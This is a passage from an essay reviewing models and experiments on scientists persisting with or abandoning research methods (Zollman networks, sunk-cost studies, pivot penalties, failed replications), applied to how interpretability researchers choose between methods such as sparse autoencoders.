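In the 2000s, the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied scientists who, unlike Kitcher's chemists, learn from one another as they go. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and tests the model he used. A small group of doctors can use an old drug, which works 50% of the time, or a new one, which works 50.1%. They know the old drug's success rate but think the new one's might be 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives the drug she currently prefers 1,000 times, then updates her opinion using her own results and those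 of the colleagues she is in touch with. If a run of bad luck turns everyone against the new drug, nobody prescribes it, so no more evidence about it comes in and the group never discovers its mistake.

Zollman found that groups of doctors who all see each other's results settle on an answer quickly but are wrong more often. Doctors arranged in a ring, each seeing only two colleagues' results, are slower but more reliable, because unlucky results reach only a few of them at a time. Strong initial opinions can also help, because doctors who hold them keep trying the new drug long enough to get past the bad luck. Disagreement helps when it lasts for a while and then ends, but when Zollman made the doctors both very stubborn and poorly connected, many groups still had not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

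Something like this happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and worked on stomach acid. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for showing that they are the main cause of ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that shows this species poorly. If a few more researchers had persisted with the bacterial hypothesis in the 1950s, the cause might have been found decades earlier.

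Rosenstock and colleagues found that Zollman's result holds only when the problem is hard. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage falls below two percentage points if the new drug works 51% of the time, and vanishes at 52.5%. It also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected group gets the right answer 99.12% of the time in an average of 20 rounds, while the ring is always right but takes 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that groups facing hard problems would do better to keep sharing everything and either require more data before dropping an option or include some people who keep testing both options. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed other assumptions, such as how scientists assess theories, and also got very different results under different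 conditions.

Later work on stubbornness has found a similar limit. In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, moderate confirmation bias often helps a simulated group because its members do not drop a good option after a few bad results. Stronger bias can hurt the group. A follow-up chapter, *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026), explains that people who resist evidence too strongly cannot give up bad beliefs, so the group stays polarised and fails to learn. Reviewing the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman accepts that diversity has little benefit on easy problems. He also describes exploration as a public good. The explorer bears the burden but everybody learns from the results, so people left to themselves may explore too little.

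None of this entitles a stubborn researcher to think her method is probably right. *Some lessons from simulations of scientific disagreements* argues that such models support, at best, steadfastness in method, which in Laudan's terms means pursuing an idea without accepting it. It is also unclear how closely interpretability resembles Zollman's hard case. Few groups test any one method, which makes settling too early more likely. But in the model, evidence about a method stops when researchers abandon it, whereas a sceptic or a student can keep testing a dictionary that is free to download after the specialists have left.

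### A worked example

Zollman's doctors treat separate patients, so one doctor's bad luck is independent of another's. When groups test a method with the same released dictionaries, their results are not independent in this way, which can reverse the decision to stop. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of any real method's prospects.

Method A starts with a 0.5 chance of being useful. If it is useful, a test of it has a 0.5 chance of finding nothing (a null result). If it is not, the chance of a null is 0.95. After four independent nulls, Bayes' rule puts the chance that A is useful at

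0.5⁴ / (0.5⁴ + 0.95⁴) ≈ 0.07.

The equal prior chances cancel out. But suppose all four groups used the same released dictionaries. If those dictionaries were badly trained, all four tests could fail together even though A is a good method, which is the Duhem problem again. If we therefore count the four nulls as only two, the exponents change from 4 to 2 and A's chance is about 0.22.

A research group now has to choose its next project. A project is worth 10 if its method is useful and nothing otherwise. A project on method A uses resources worth 1, because the tools already exist. Method B has a 0.4 chance of being useful, but a project on it uses resources worth 3, because the group would have to build the tools. The expected net value of a project on B is therefore 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1.0.

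| Evidence against A | Chance that A is useful | Value of A | Value of B if it costs 3 | Value of B if it costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent nulls | 0.07 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Four nulls that count as two | 0.22 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The group should switch to B in the first case and stay with A in the second, although it has read four negative papers in both. As in the earlier inequality, the calculation excludes past spending on A, and the difference of 2 between the costs is the switching cost *S*. The two options break even at a chance of 0.2, so a third fully independent null would be enough to make B the better choice.

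Counting four nulls as two is a judgement, but a group can get a similar figure from a more explicit assumption. Suppose that, even if A is useful, there is a one in five chance that the released dictionaries are so poor that every test on them fails. If the overall chance of a null from a useful method is still 0.5, the chance that A is useful after four nulls is 0.21. A fifth null from the same dictionaries would leave it at 0.21. A null from a freshly trained set would lower it to 0.12, and the group should then move to B.

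The fresh test has option value because it has about a one in seven chance of succeeding, which would raise A's value to about 6.3, and if it fails, the group can still turn to B. On these numbers, the group should be willing to spend up to about 0.66 on the test, or two-thirds of the cost of a whole project on A. A defender of A who blames the shared dictionaries has a fair point, but it commits her to running this test, or at least to caring about the result.

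Palmer's thousand biopsies had the same weakness as the four papers, because one unsuitable stain could spoil every biopsy. Readers are likely to miss this kind of dependence, since people in an experiment mentioned in Zollman's review discounted repeated information less than they should have. The same discount applies to positive results, so four successes with one set of dictionaries are also weaker evidence than they seem.

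If a funder pays for B's tools, the cost of a project on B falls to 1 and B is worth 3.0. B is then the better choice in both cases, and would be after even a single null result for A. Whether the funder's spending is worthwhile depends on how many groups will use the tools. If the four nulls count as two and only one group uses the tools, the funder spends 2 to move that group from a project worth 1.2 to one worth 3.0, a slight overall loss. With two groups, and assuming that the second success is worth as much as the first, the same spending produces a total gain of about 3.7.

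## Experiments on people who have invested in a losing course

In the formal models, people persist because they have something to gain, such as a better reputation or the chance to learn more before deciding. Psychologists try to remove those gains by giving two groups the same prospects but different pasts. If the groups then choose differently, the past must be the reason.

### Responsibility for the first decision

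Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked 240 business students to play the financial officer of a company whose income was falling. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for development, and the other half read that somebody else had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, before dividing another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had picked a losing division themselves gave it about $13 million, while students who read that somebody else had picked it gave it a little over $9 million.

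A struggling division may need money more than a healthy one does, so giving it more is not necessarily a mistake. The evidence for escalation is the gap of nearly $4 million between students who had chosen the division and students who had inherited it, since both groups saw the same figures. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues proposed in *Preference-based escalation* (2009) that this gap could reflect the students' preferences. Those who chose a division presumably thought it the better bet, whereas many of those who inherited it would have picked the other one.

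Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the gap. Singer and Singer (1986) recreated the condition in which Staw's students had escalated, but their own students either cut the failing division's funds or split the money about evenly. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation but that neither was necessary. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave Staw's case to 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into whichever division was doing well. It made no detectable difference whether they had made the first choice themselves.

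Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw had asked the students responsible for the first choice to write a short justification of it. The replicators thought this step was irrelevant to the hypothesis and likely to affect what people remembered, but writing down one's reasons may be part of what commits people to a choice. Researchers often write down their reasons in grant applications and introductions to papers.

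Two more recent attempts were more favourable to Staw's result. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that participants reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news came with a financial loss. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support. Responsibility probably matters in some settings, but Staw's experiment alone is not enough to conclude that the founder of a research method will cling to it.

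### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer varied the size of the past investment by having a university theatre's ticket office sell season tickets for $15, $13 or $8, with the price assigned at random. They excluded six people who were buying as couples, which left 54 customers. Over the first five plays, customers who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for the $13 group and 3.29 for the $8 group. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

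The season-ticket experiment is the most naturalistic in the early literature, but its evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The overall analysis found no significant effect of price, and the differences in attendance during the first half of the season were significant only on a one-sided test. People who had saved $7 also went about as often as people who had saved $2, which is odd if the amount sunk drives attendance. Perhaps any discount makes a ticket seem less valuable.

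The questionnaires gave much larger effects. In one, an airline president has spent $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect. With the work 90% complete, a rival brings out a faster and cheaper one. Asked whether the president should spend the last 10% of the funds, 41 of 48 students said yes. In another version, nothing has yet been spent, and an employee suggests using the last $1 million of the research budget to build the same inferior plane. Only 10 of 60 students said yes. But the first plane was nearly finished, so some of the 41 may simply have wanted to complete it.

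In another questionnaire, students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for a more enjoyable one to Wisconsin, both on the same weekend. Just over half chose Michigan, which Arkes and Blumer attributed to the larger sunk cost. Other students imagined winning a free trip to one of the two places, with the same values attached. Just over half of them also chose Michigan, although they had paid nothing. Arkes and Blumer concluded that personal involvement is hard to manipulate in a questionnaire, but it seems more likely that people wanted the Michigan trip because it was more expensive.

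Economics students who had studied sunk costs that same semester also answered the ski question. About a third chose the $100 trip, a similar share to psychology students who had never taken economics, so knowing what a sunk cost is doesn't seem to protect people much from the error.

One explanation comes from prospect theory, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that losing *x* dollars hurts by √*x*, that a football ticket costs $16, and that sitting through a blizzard is as bad as losing $9. Suppose also that the game is worth exactly the blizzard, so its value is √9 = 3. Someone with a free ticket is indifferent. For someone who paid, staying at home means a loss of 16, which hurts by 4. Going means the game plus a combined loss of 25, for a total of

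3 − √25 = −2.

He goes, because the blizzard adds little to the pain of a loss he has already taken.

Arkes and Blumer preferred a simpler explanation, that people hate to seem wasteful. They asked students to imagine having bought two identical dinners, one for $3 and one for $5, and having to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a later registered replication of Arkes's work on this motive, reproduced the results of two of the three studies it repeated. But waste cannot fully explain the sunk cost effect, because in the two preregistered experiments of *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people persisted more after investing effort even when stopping would waste nothing.

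### The pooled evidence and the larger replications

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 35 years of work on escalation, with sunk costs as one of many possible causes. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled 100 results on sunk costs alone. It separated decisions about whether to use something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about whether to put more into an unfinished project. Research mostly involves the second kind, for which the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. An effect of that size means that a person with a large sunk cost will be more willing to continue than a person with a small one or none about 62% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

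Results vary a lot around the average. Roth and colleagues mention a treasure-hunting computer game in which most players ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging. They also describe a large field experiment in Zambia, where households that had paid more for water purifier did not use more of it. They acknowledge that some published results mix sunk costs with other influences. They calculated that it would take 148 more results averaging zero to bring the overall effect down to 0.2. This gives some reassurance about unpublished studies, but it does not address selective reporting within the published ones.

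Some people honour sunk costs in real choices as well as hypothetical ones. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for one that was plainly better, and 23% refused. The researchers attribute about a third of the effect to people's tendency to overvalue whatever they own. However, Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same participants showed the effect in hypothetical stories and its reverse when they made real choices.

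Roth and colleagues excluded investments of time unless a study had given them a monetary value, but time is most of what a researcher invests in a method. Dilip Soman's influential 2001 experiments suggested that people largely ignore the time they have spent. Petrov, Chan and colleagues repeated three of them with 821 Americans in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023). Past time counted for less than past money when participants chose between tickets, but both counted when they chose which project to work on. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the effect there was 0.23 for money and 0.32 for time, compared with Soman's 0.02 for time. This suggests that six months spent on a dictionary could sway a researcher's choice between projects, although the participants were responding to hypothetical scenarios.

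### Groups and other people's investments

Deciding in a group does not reliably stop people from investing more in a losing course. Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984) ran a version of Staw's experiment with individuals and with small groups. Both put more money into a failing course if they had made the original decision. Glen Whyte (1993) found that groups escalated more than individuals when deciding about projects with sunk costs. Discussion can expose a bad argument for continuing, but members can also pick up new bad arguments from each other.

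People also respond to other people's investments. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, participants persisted more when a partner had put in the effort. They also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decisions. The experimenters had not predicted this second result, but it fits the reputation models.

This makes it less informative to compare a method's founders with the people who inherited it. A new member who keeps a failing dictionary project going out of respect for the year a colleague lost on it would behave just like the colleague, so the comparison would not show the effect.

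### Identity-protective reasoning

People with no investment in a course may still resist a result because it embarrasses their group. The most famous experiment on this is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* by Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017), who gave 1,111 American adults a small table of numbers to interpret. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among those who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The correct comparison is between rates of improvement, which were about 75% for users and 84% for non-users, so the cream seems to do harm. Someone who compares only the counts, 223 with 75 or with 107, would conclude that it works.

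Other participants saw the same numbers as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with cities in place of patients and crime in place of rashes. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so the right answer favoured the ban for only half of them. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, but on the handgun ban they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Among the more numerate, people were 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. Kahan interprets this to mean that people accept the easy reading when they like it and do the arithmetic when they don't, which only helps those who can do the arithmetic.

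The claim that skill makes the bias worse has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that politics affected people's answers, but did not find that it affected numerate people more. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. It would therefore be rash to assume that being good at mathematics makes interpretability researchers especially prone to fooling themselves.

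A deeper problem with applying this experiment here is that its design cannot separate loyalty to a group from confidence in a belief. Its participants had political identities, often held for decades, and strong opinions about guns. Someone who is sure that gun bans fail has a reason to doubt a table suggesting that they work, even if nobody she knows will learn her answer.

### When the participants are scientists

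Michael Mahoney (1977) sent 75 reviewers for a journal of behavioural psychology a manuscript on whether rewards undermine children's interest in a task. The introduction and methods were the same for everyone, but the results differed, and some reviewers got no results. Behavioural psychologists use rewards in much of their work, so a finding that rewards undermine interest was unwelcome. Reviewers who got that finding rated the methods much lower than those who got the opposite one. The manuscript also contained an accidental inconsistency, which about 71% of the reviewers with unwelcome results noticed, compared with 25% of those with welcome results.

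Jonathan Koehler (1993) also found that people rated research more highly when it agreed with their beliefs, first among science graduate students judging studies of an invented controversy, and then among parapsychologists and sceptics judging studies of extrasensory perception. The difference in ratings was larger for broad judgements, such as overall quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Among the students, it was also larger for those with stronger prior beliefs.

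Koehler pointed out that some of this may be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that an effect is real and, before reading a study, thinks it is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound study gets the right answer 95% of the time and a flawed study 50% of the time. If the study finds the effect, the chance that it is sound rises to 63%. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to 22%, so she has good reason to be more suspicious of a study that finds no effect.

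But by the same numbers, the unwelcome result should lower her confidence in the effect from 90% to 77%. A reviewer who marks the study down and stays at 90% has used her prior belief to dismiss the evidence. She also has less reason for suspicion when the methods are fully described, because she can reasonably infer only hidden flaws from a surprising result. That may be why Koehler's scientists disagreed less about particulars. A group reviewing an unfavourable paper on its own method could therefore score the specific choices (the baseline, the data split, the tuning budget) before anyone gives an overall opinion.

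Neither experiment followed anyone long enough to see a belief change. In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), McDiarmid and colleagues asked research psychologists how large various published effects were, before and after four big replication projects released their results. The psychologists moved towards the new results by about as much as they had predicted, but by less than Bayesian updating would require if they trusted the replications. McDiarmid and colleagues found no evidence that people became more critical of a replication when doing so would have protected their earlier belief, or that personal investment in an effect made them update less.

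This is the most relevant of these experiments to sunk costs in research, and its result is fairly encouraging. Its large limitation is that psychologists can write a smaller number on a questionnaire without giving anything up, whereas dropping a line of work may cost them a grant. In Laudan's terms, McDiarmid and colleagues measured what scientists accept, not what they pursue. A researcher could lower her estimate of SAEs after every bad result and continue to train new ones.

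Scientists who have built careers on a theory may be harder to persuade. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two leading theories of consciousness, integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory. Supporters of both had agreed in advance what each predicted, and neutral laboratories then recorded brain activity from 256 people. Some predictions of each theory succeeded, but the recordings did not show the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that the first theory required, or the burst of activity that the second predicted when an image disappeared. Neither camp gave up its theory. When the team presented early results in 2023, Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, conceded a 25-year-old bet that science would by then have found a clear neural signature of consciousness. He said he would happily make the same bet again. Lakatos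 thought scientists could reasonably stay with a losing theory, provided they kept its failures on the record.

### From one sitting to years of work

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers who made a single choice. For decisions about continuing a project, Roth and colleagues found smaller effects outside student samples, which suggests that studies of students exaggerate the problem. They also found larger effects when more time separated the first decision from the next, so short experiments may understate it. However, much of that time was fictional, as in Staw's case, where five years pass partway through a questionnaire. In the theatre experiment, which took place over actual months, the effect had disappeared by the second half of the season.

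A few experiments have used participants closer to the people who face these decisions at work. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*, tested two pieces of advice for managers in a working organisation. They found conditional support for one, which was to separate responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers, who decide which new products to keep developing. They found that having persisted with a failing project affected later escalation differently from having dropped a promising one. Students have usually made neither mistake, but a senior researcher may have made both, and which one she remembers better could matter more than what she has spent on her current method.

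The best evidence on whole research teams concerns bias rather than sunk costs. Borjas and Breznau, in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (2024), used an experiment in which 71 teams of researchers spent days analysing the same data to determine whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration reported more positive effects, and teams that opposed it reported more negative ones. Other participants scored the teams' methods and gave lower marks to teams at the two extremes. But the teams' opinions were not randomly assigned, so differences in skill or training could account for some of the pattern.

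No published experiment appears to have tested alignment researchers for any of these effects. They differ from the usual participants in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effects. A team that trains dictionaries sees new results every week, so it has many chances to notice that it is losing, whereas Staw's students had one. It also has colleagues, fellows and users who would be disappointed if it stopped, and the experiments on partners suggest that their investments would influence its decision too. The team must also weigh real switching costs and forecasts, while a student with an imaginary airline has little to consider except the $10 million. These other considerations may outweigh a sunk cost effect or make it harder to detect.

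## What publication and career records show about changing direction

A researcher who changes direction has to learn a new literature and win new readers. In *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the further a paper lies from its author's earlier work, the less impact it tends to have, an effect they call the pivot penalty. The final version, which *Nature* published in 2025, covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents.

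### The pivot penalty

To measure how far a researcher has moved, Hill and colleagues compare the journals she cites. Let *R* be a list of how often her papers from the previous three years cite each journal, and *r* the same list for her new paper. The size of the pivot is

Φ = 1 − (*r* · *R*) / (‖*r*‖ ‖*R*‖).

Φ is 0 if a researcher's new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as her recent papers, and 1 if it cites none of the journals they cited. Suppose her recent papers cite journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times. If her next paper cites B 12 times and a new journal, C, 5 times, Φ is 1 − 480/(50 × 13), or about 0.26. If it cites B 5 times and C 12 times, Φ is about 0.69. The median for papers published in 2020 on subjects other than COVID-19 was 0.60, so the second case is not extreme. For patents, Hill and colleagues use technology codes instead of journals.

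A paper counts as high impact here if it is among the most cited 5% in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% are high impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. For patents, the figures are 8.0% and 3.8%. Larger pivots are associated with lower impact in 93% of the 154 scientific fields, and the drop in impact has grown steeper over the past five decades.

Some of this gap could arise because weaker researchers change direction more. Hill and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's papers with the same person's other papers. Papers with the smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to have high impact than the researcher's other work, and those with the largest pivots were 1.8 points less likely. That leaves a gap of 3.9 points, about three-quarters of the original 5.2. This comparison removes lasting differences between researchers,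 but it does not account for when they pivot. Someone may change direction because their old line of work has stopped producing results, and their next paper might have done badly whatever its topic.

COVID-19 gave researchers a reason to change direction that was unrelated to how their own work was going. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, the team compared 83,000 papers on COVID-19 with 2.63 million others from 2020. The COVID-19 papers involved unusually large pivots (median 0.82). They had more impact than the average paper, but those by researchers who had moved further from their earlier work had less impact than those by researchers who already had relevant expertise. Researchers chose whether to join, though, so even this comparison is not a proper experiment.

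In the same preprint, Hill and colleagues also looked at cases where existing findings turned out to be wrong or unreliable, which gave people a reason to leave the affected line of research. These cases are closer to the problem of failing methods. Researchers moved unusually far after such events, although the penalty still applied to them. If sunk costs held scientists tightly, they should have stayed close to the damaged line. But the average move does not show how many people stayed, or whether those who had invested most were the slowest to leave.

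The penalty could come from losing an audience or from lacking skills. When a researcher publishes papers with different pivot sizes in the same journal, the penalty is about 28% less steep, so familiarity with the audience probably explains part of it, but most of it remains. Patents are also 43% less likely to cite papers with the largest pivots than those with the smallest, and judging by share prices, patents with the largest pivots are worth 29% less to the companies that own them. Inventors and investors presumably care little about an academic's standing in her old field. Papers with large pivots tend to combine sources in unusual ways, but they make less use of the established combinations that most high-impact papers rely on. Large pivots are even scarcer among the top 0.1% of papers than among the top 5%, so rare successes do not make up for the penalty.

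All this is evidence of switching costs, and keeping the same direction to avoid them is not a fallacy. The penalty lowers the left-hand side of the inequality *V*′ − *S* > *V*.

How much the study should influence an alignment researcher depends on where she is thinking of moving. If she goes from training SAEs to AI policy, she will cite different journals and should expect roughly the full penalty. A move from SAEs to linear probes would barely register on Φ, because she would cite much the same conferences as before. She may still need to learn new software, which Φ does not measure, but the study gives her little reason to keep using an SAE where a probe works better.

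### What the penalty leaves out

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, obtained one review of the preprint. According to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025), the reviewer admired the data and the breadth of the result but thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in editorial preferences at journals, and questioned why the study measured distance by journal when fields were available. Hill and colleagues had a good answer to the last point, because they had repeated the analysis with broad field codes and found much the same.

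The objection about timing is more serious. When a researcher moves to a new area and stays there, her first few papers count as large pivots. After three years, her new papers will cite the same journals as her recent ones and count as small pivots. If she then does brilliant work, it counts as a success for staying in the same area. Hill and colleagues also tried comparing each paper with all of a researcher's earlier work, which delays this effect but doesn't remove it. The penalty therefore applies mainly to the first papers after a move, and may be a poor guide to the next twenty years. Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, similarly told Physics World that shifting direction is difficult and puts researchers at a disadvantage "at least initially".

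The neglected benefits may also go to other people. Physicists who turned to biology helped to found molecular biology, and they contributed much more to that field than the citations to their first biology papers reflect. In Kitcher's model, a community can also gain when someone takes up a method that is a bad bet for her. The pivot penalty shows why she might refuse, but not whether her refusal would leave the community better off.

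### Changing direction early

Hill and colleagues found the penalty only slightly weaker early in careers, although beginners should largely escape it if it comes from reputations and contacts that take years to build. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier stage in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at one large university. More than a third of the applicants wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, a change of average size lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, from a baseline of 15.0%. An undergraduate average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale reduced the chance by about as much.

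Of the applicants who enrolled, those who had changed subject took longer to finish, and their rate of graduating at any given time was about 11% lower. But they published about as much as the others and received about as many citations, perhaps because a doctorate gives people time to learn a subject before they publish in it. So the main drawback of changing subject for beginners seems to be the extra time it takes, which suggests that a fellow who has spent a few months on one method could leave it without losing much. Xiang and colleagues also found no reliable sign that changing subject made exceptional success more likely.

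Staying too long on a first topic may also have drawbacks. Mattsson and Shibayama (2025), in *Shaping scientific careers*, surveyed 270 life scientists about their training and traced what they published in the 15 years after their doctorates. Scientists' work was more novel the longer they had spent on their first topic, but only up to a point, after which more time was associated with less novelty. Mattsson and Shibayama attribute the decline to saturation and lock-in. Lock-in sounds like a sunk cost, but the decline could also occur because scientists run out of new things to say about a topic, or because those who stay on it were less adventurous to begin with.

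*Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science* (Yang, 2025), a study of 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers from 1950 to 2020, gives a much more favourable picture of changing direction. According to the literature survey *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), Yang found that an increase of one standard deviation in topic switching made papers 39% more likely to be disruptive, and that scientists have been switching less over time. The 39% figure does not separate beginners from veterans, so it does not show when in a career it is best to switch.

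Yang and Hill and colleagues seem to disagree about whether moving is good for research, but they measure different outcomes. The usual disruption index looks at later papers that cite a given paper, its references or both. If *a* of them cite the paper but none of its references, *b* cite both, and *c* cite only the references, the index is

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

A high score is meant to show that a paper has displaced the work it was built on, but a newcomer's score can rise without that happening. If she cites work from her old field, readers in the new field may cite her paper without looking at those references, which raises *a* relative to *b*. A paper with unusual sources and few readers could therefore do badly in Hill's study and well in Yang's. This may not explain all of Yang's result, but it makes the 39% hard to interpret as a benefit of switching.

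### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in biomedicine. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. For each paper that one of these scientists led in the last five years of life, the economists used an algorithm to find other papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts, and treated these as a small subfield. They compared 3,076 such subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists survived.

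This design is much stronger than following people who choose to move, because a scientist's death usually has nothing to do with whether the research was going well. The two sets of subfields were also on similar paths before the deaths. Afterwards, the dead scientist's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers beforehand, so total output rose slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance.

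The extra papers mostly came from people outside the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on different earlier research, and many of their papers were highly cited. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations, but no more that ranked in the bottom quarter.

Outsiders had evidently stayed away while the leader was alive. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that leaders had kept them out by controlling grants and journals. Fewer than 1% of the 452 leaders sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The economists concluded that the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was itself enough to discourage people. They found more suggestive evidence of gatekeeping by surviving collaborators, since outsiders entered less where those collaborators could limit access to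 funding or publication.

The result does not show that the leaders stuck with their methods because of sunk costs. Nobody had refuted those methods, so the leaders were not persisting with a failing approach. The result even gives some reason to doubt that past investment keeps collaborators in a subfield. Collaborators published much less there after the leader died, even though they still could not recover the years they had spent on it. They may have lost a source of ideas and money, which would make it harder to continue however they felt about those years. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier tests found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories.

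They warn against applying their figures to fields that are organised differently, as interpretability is. The mechanism is still worth considering there, because it doesn't depend on anyone being stubborn. Even if the leaders of a small field judge the evidence fairly, one method can dominate because people with other ideas expect a poor reception and work on something else. Interviewing only the people who use the method would miss them.

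### When a replication fails

Psychology offers a more direct test of how researchers respond to negative evidence. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) tracked citations of four well-known findings that had been strongly contradicted by large, multi-laboratory replications. One was the claim that people find cartoons funnier if they hold a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile. After the replications, favourable citations of the original studies fell a little and unfavourable ones rose a little. Most papers that cited an original study did not mention the replication. Of those that cited both and still favoured the original, only about half explicitly defended it.

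This is a weak response to negative evidence, but it is poor evidence of sunk costs. Citing a study takes one line, and many of the people who cited these four had probably never worked on the effects. They may have copied a reference from an older paper. The psychologists McDiarmid and colleagues questioned did change their minds after seeing replication results. The difference suggests that many authors had not heard about the replications, or that nobody had required them to respond. Reviewers could fix much of this by asking authors to cite the replications.

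Authors who cited both studies without defending either choice are harder to excuse. By citing the replication, they barely met Lakatos's condition of keeping failures on the record. They might have had good reasons to doubt it, but they did not state them, so readers cannot assess them.

### When a tool becomes cheap

In November 2010, Microsoft released the Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox games console that cost about $150. Within days, hobbyists had worked out how to connect it to an ordinary computer. This gave researchers who studied human movement or robot vision a cheap way to do work that had previously required specialised equipment and skills. *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) uses the Kinect's release to study how a tool changes what researchers in computer science and electrical engineering work on.

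Researchers produced more ideas after the Kinect arrived, and those ideas were more varied and further from their earlier work. This was true of researchers who had already published on motion sensing, and more so of those who had not. The Kinect was not designed for research, so its arrival was not a response to promising developments in the field. That makes it fairly good evidence that a tool can draw researchers to a topic by making it easier to enter.

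This also matches the worked example about methods A and B, in which a group switches once someone else has supplied the tools. The veterans' response is the most relevant to sunk costs, because they had already invested in older ways of sensing motion and changed direction anyway. They moved less than the newcomers, which may reflect some attachment to their old equipment, but they also had less reason to move because they were already working on the topic. In alignment, free dictionaries may attract people to SAEs in the same way.

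### What citations can stand for

Most of these studies use citations to judge whether a change of direction was worthwhile. This can mislead, because the failed replications show that a finding can keep collecting favourable citations after losing most of its support.

Citation counts also depend on how many researchers could cite a paper. Hill and colleagues compare each paper with others from the same field and year, but they divide all of science into only 154 fields. A fashionable method and a neglected one will therefore often fall in the same field, even though a paper on the fashionable method has more potential readers who need to cite it. Crowding deters Kitcher's prize-seekers, but it can attract researchers who want citations. A researcher who leaves a popular method for a more useful but less popular one could therefore receive fewer citations while doing better research. Her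 career would give her a reason to stay, even though the field would benefit if she moved.

Findings about topic switching also vary with how it is measured. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) describes one study in which physicists who switched topics more had fewer citations, and another that found a strong positive relation between switching and citation growth. It attributes these contradictions partly to how researchers measure switching and partly to flaws in study design.

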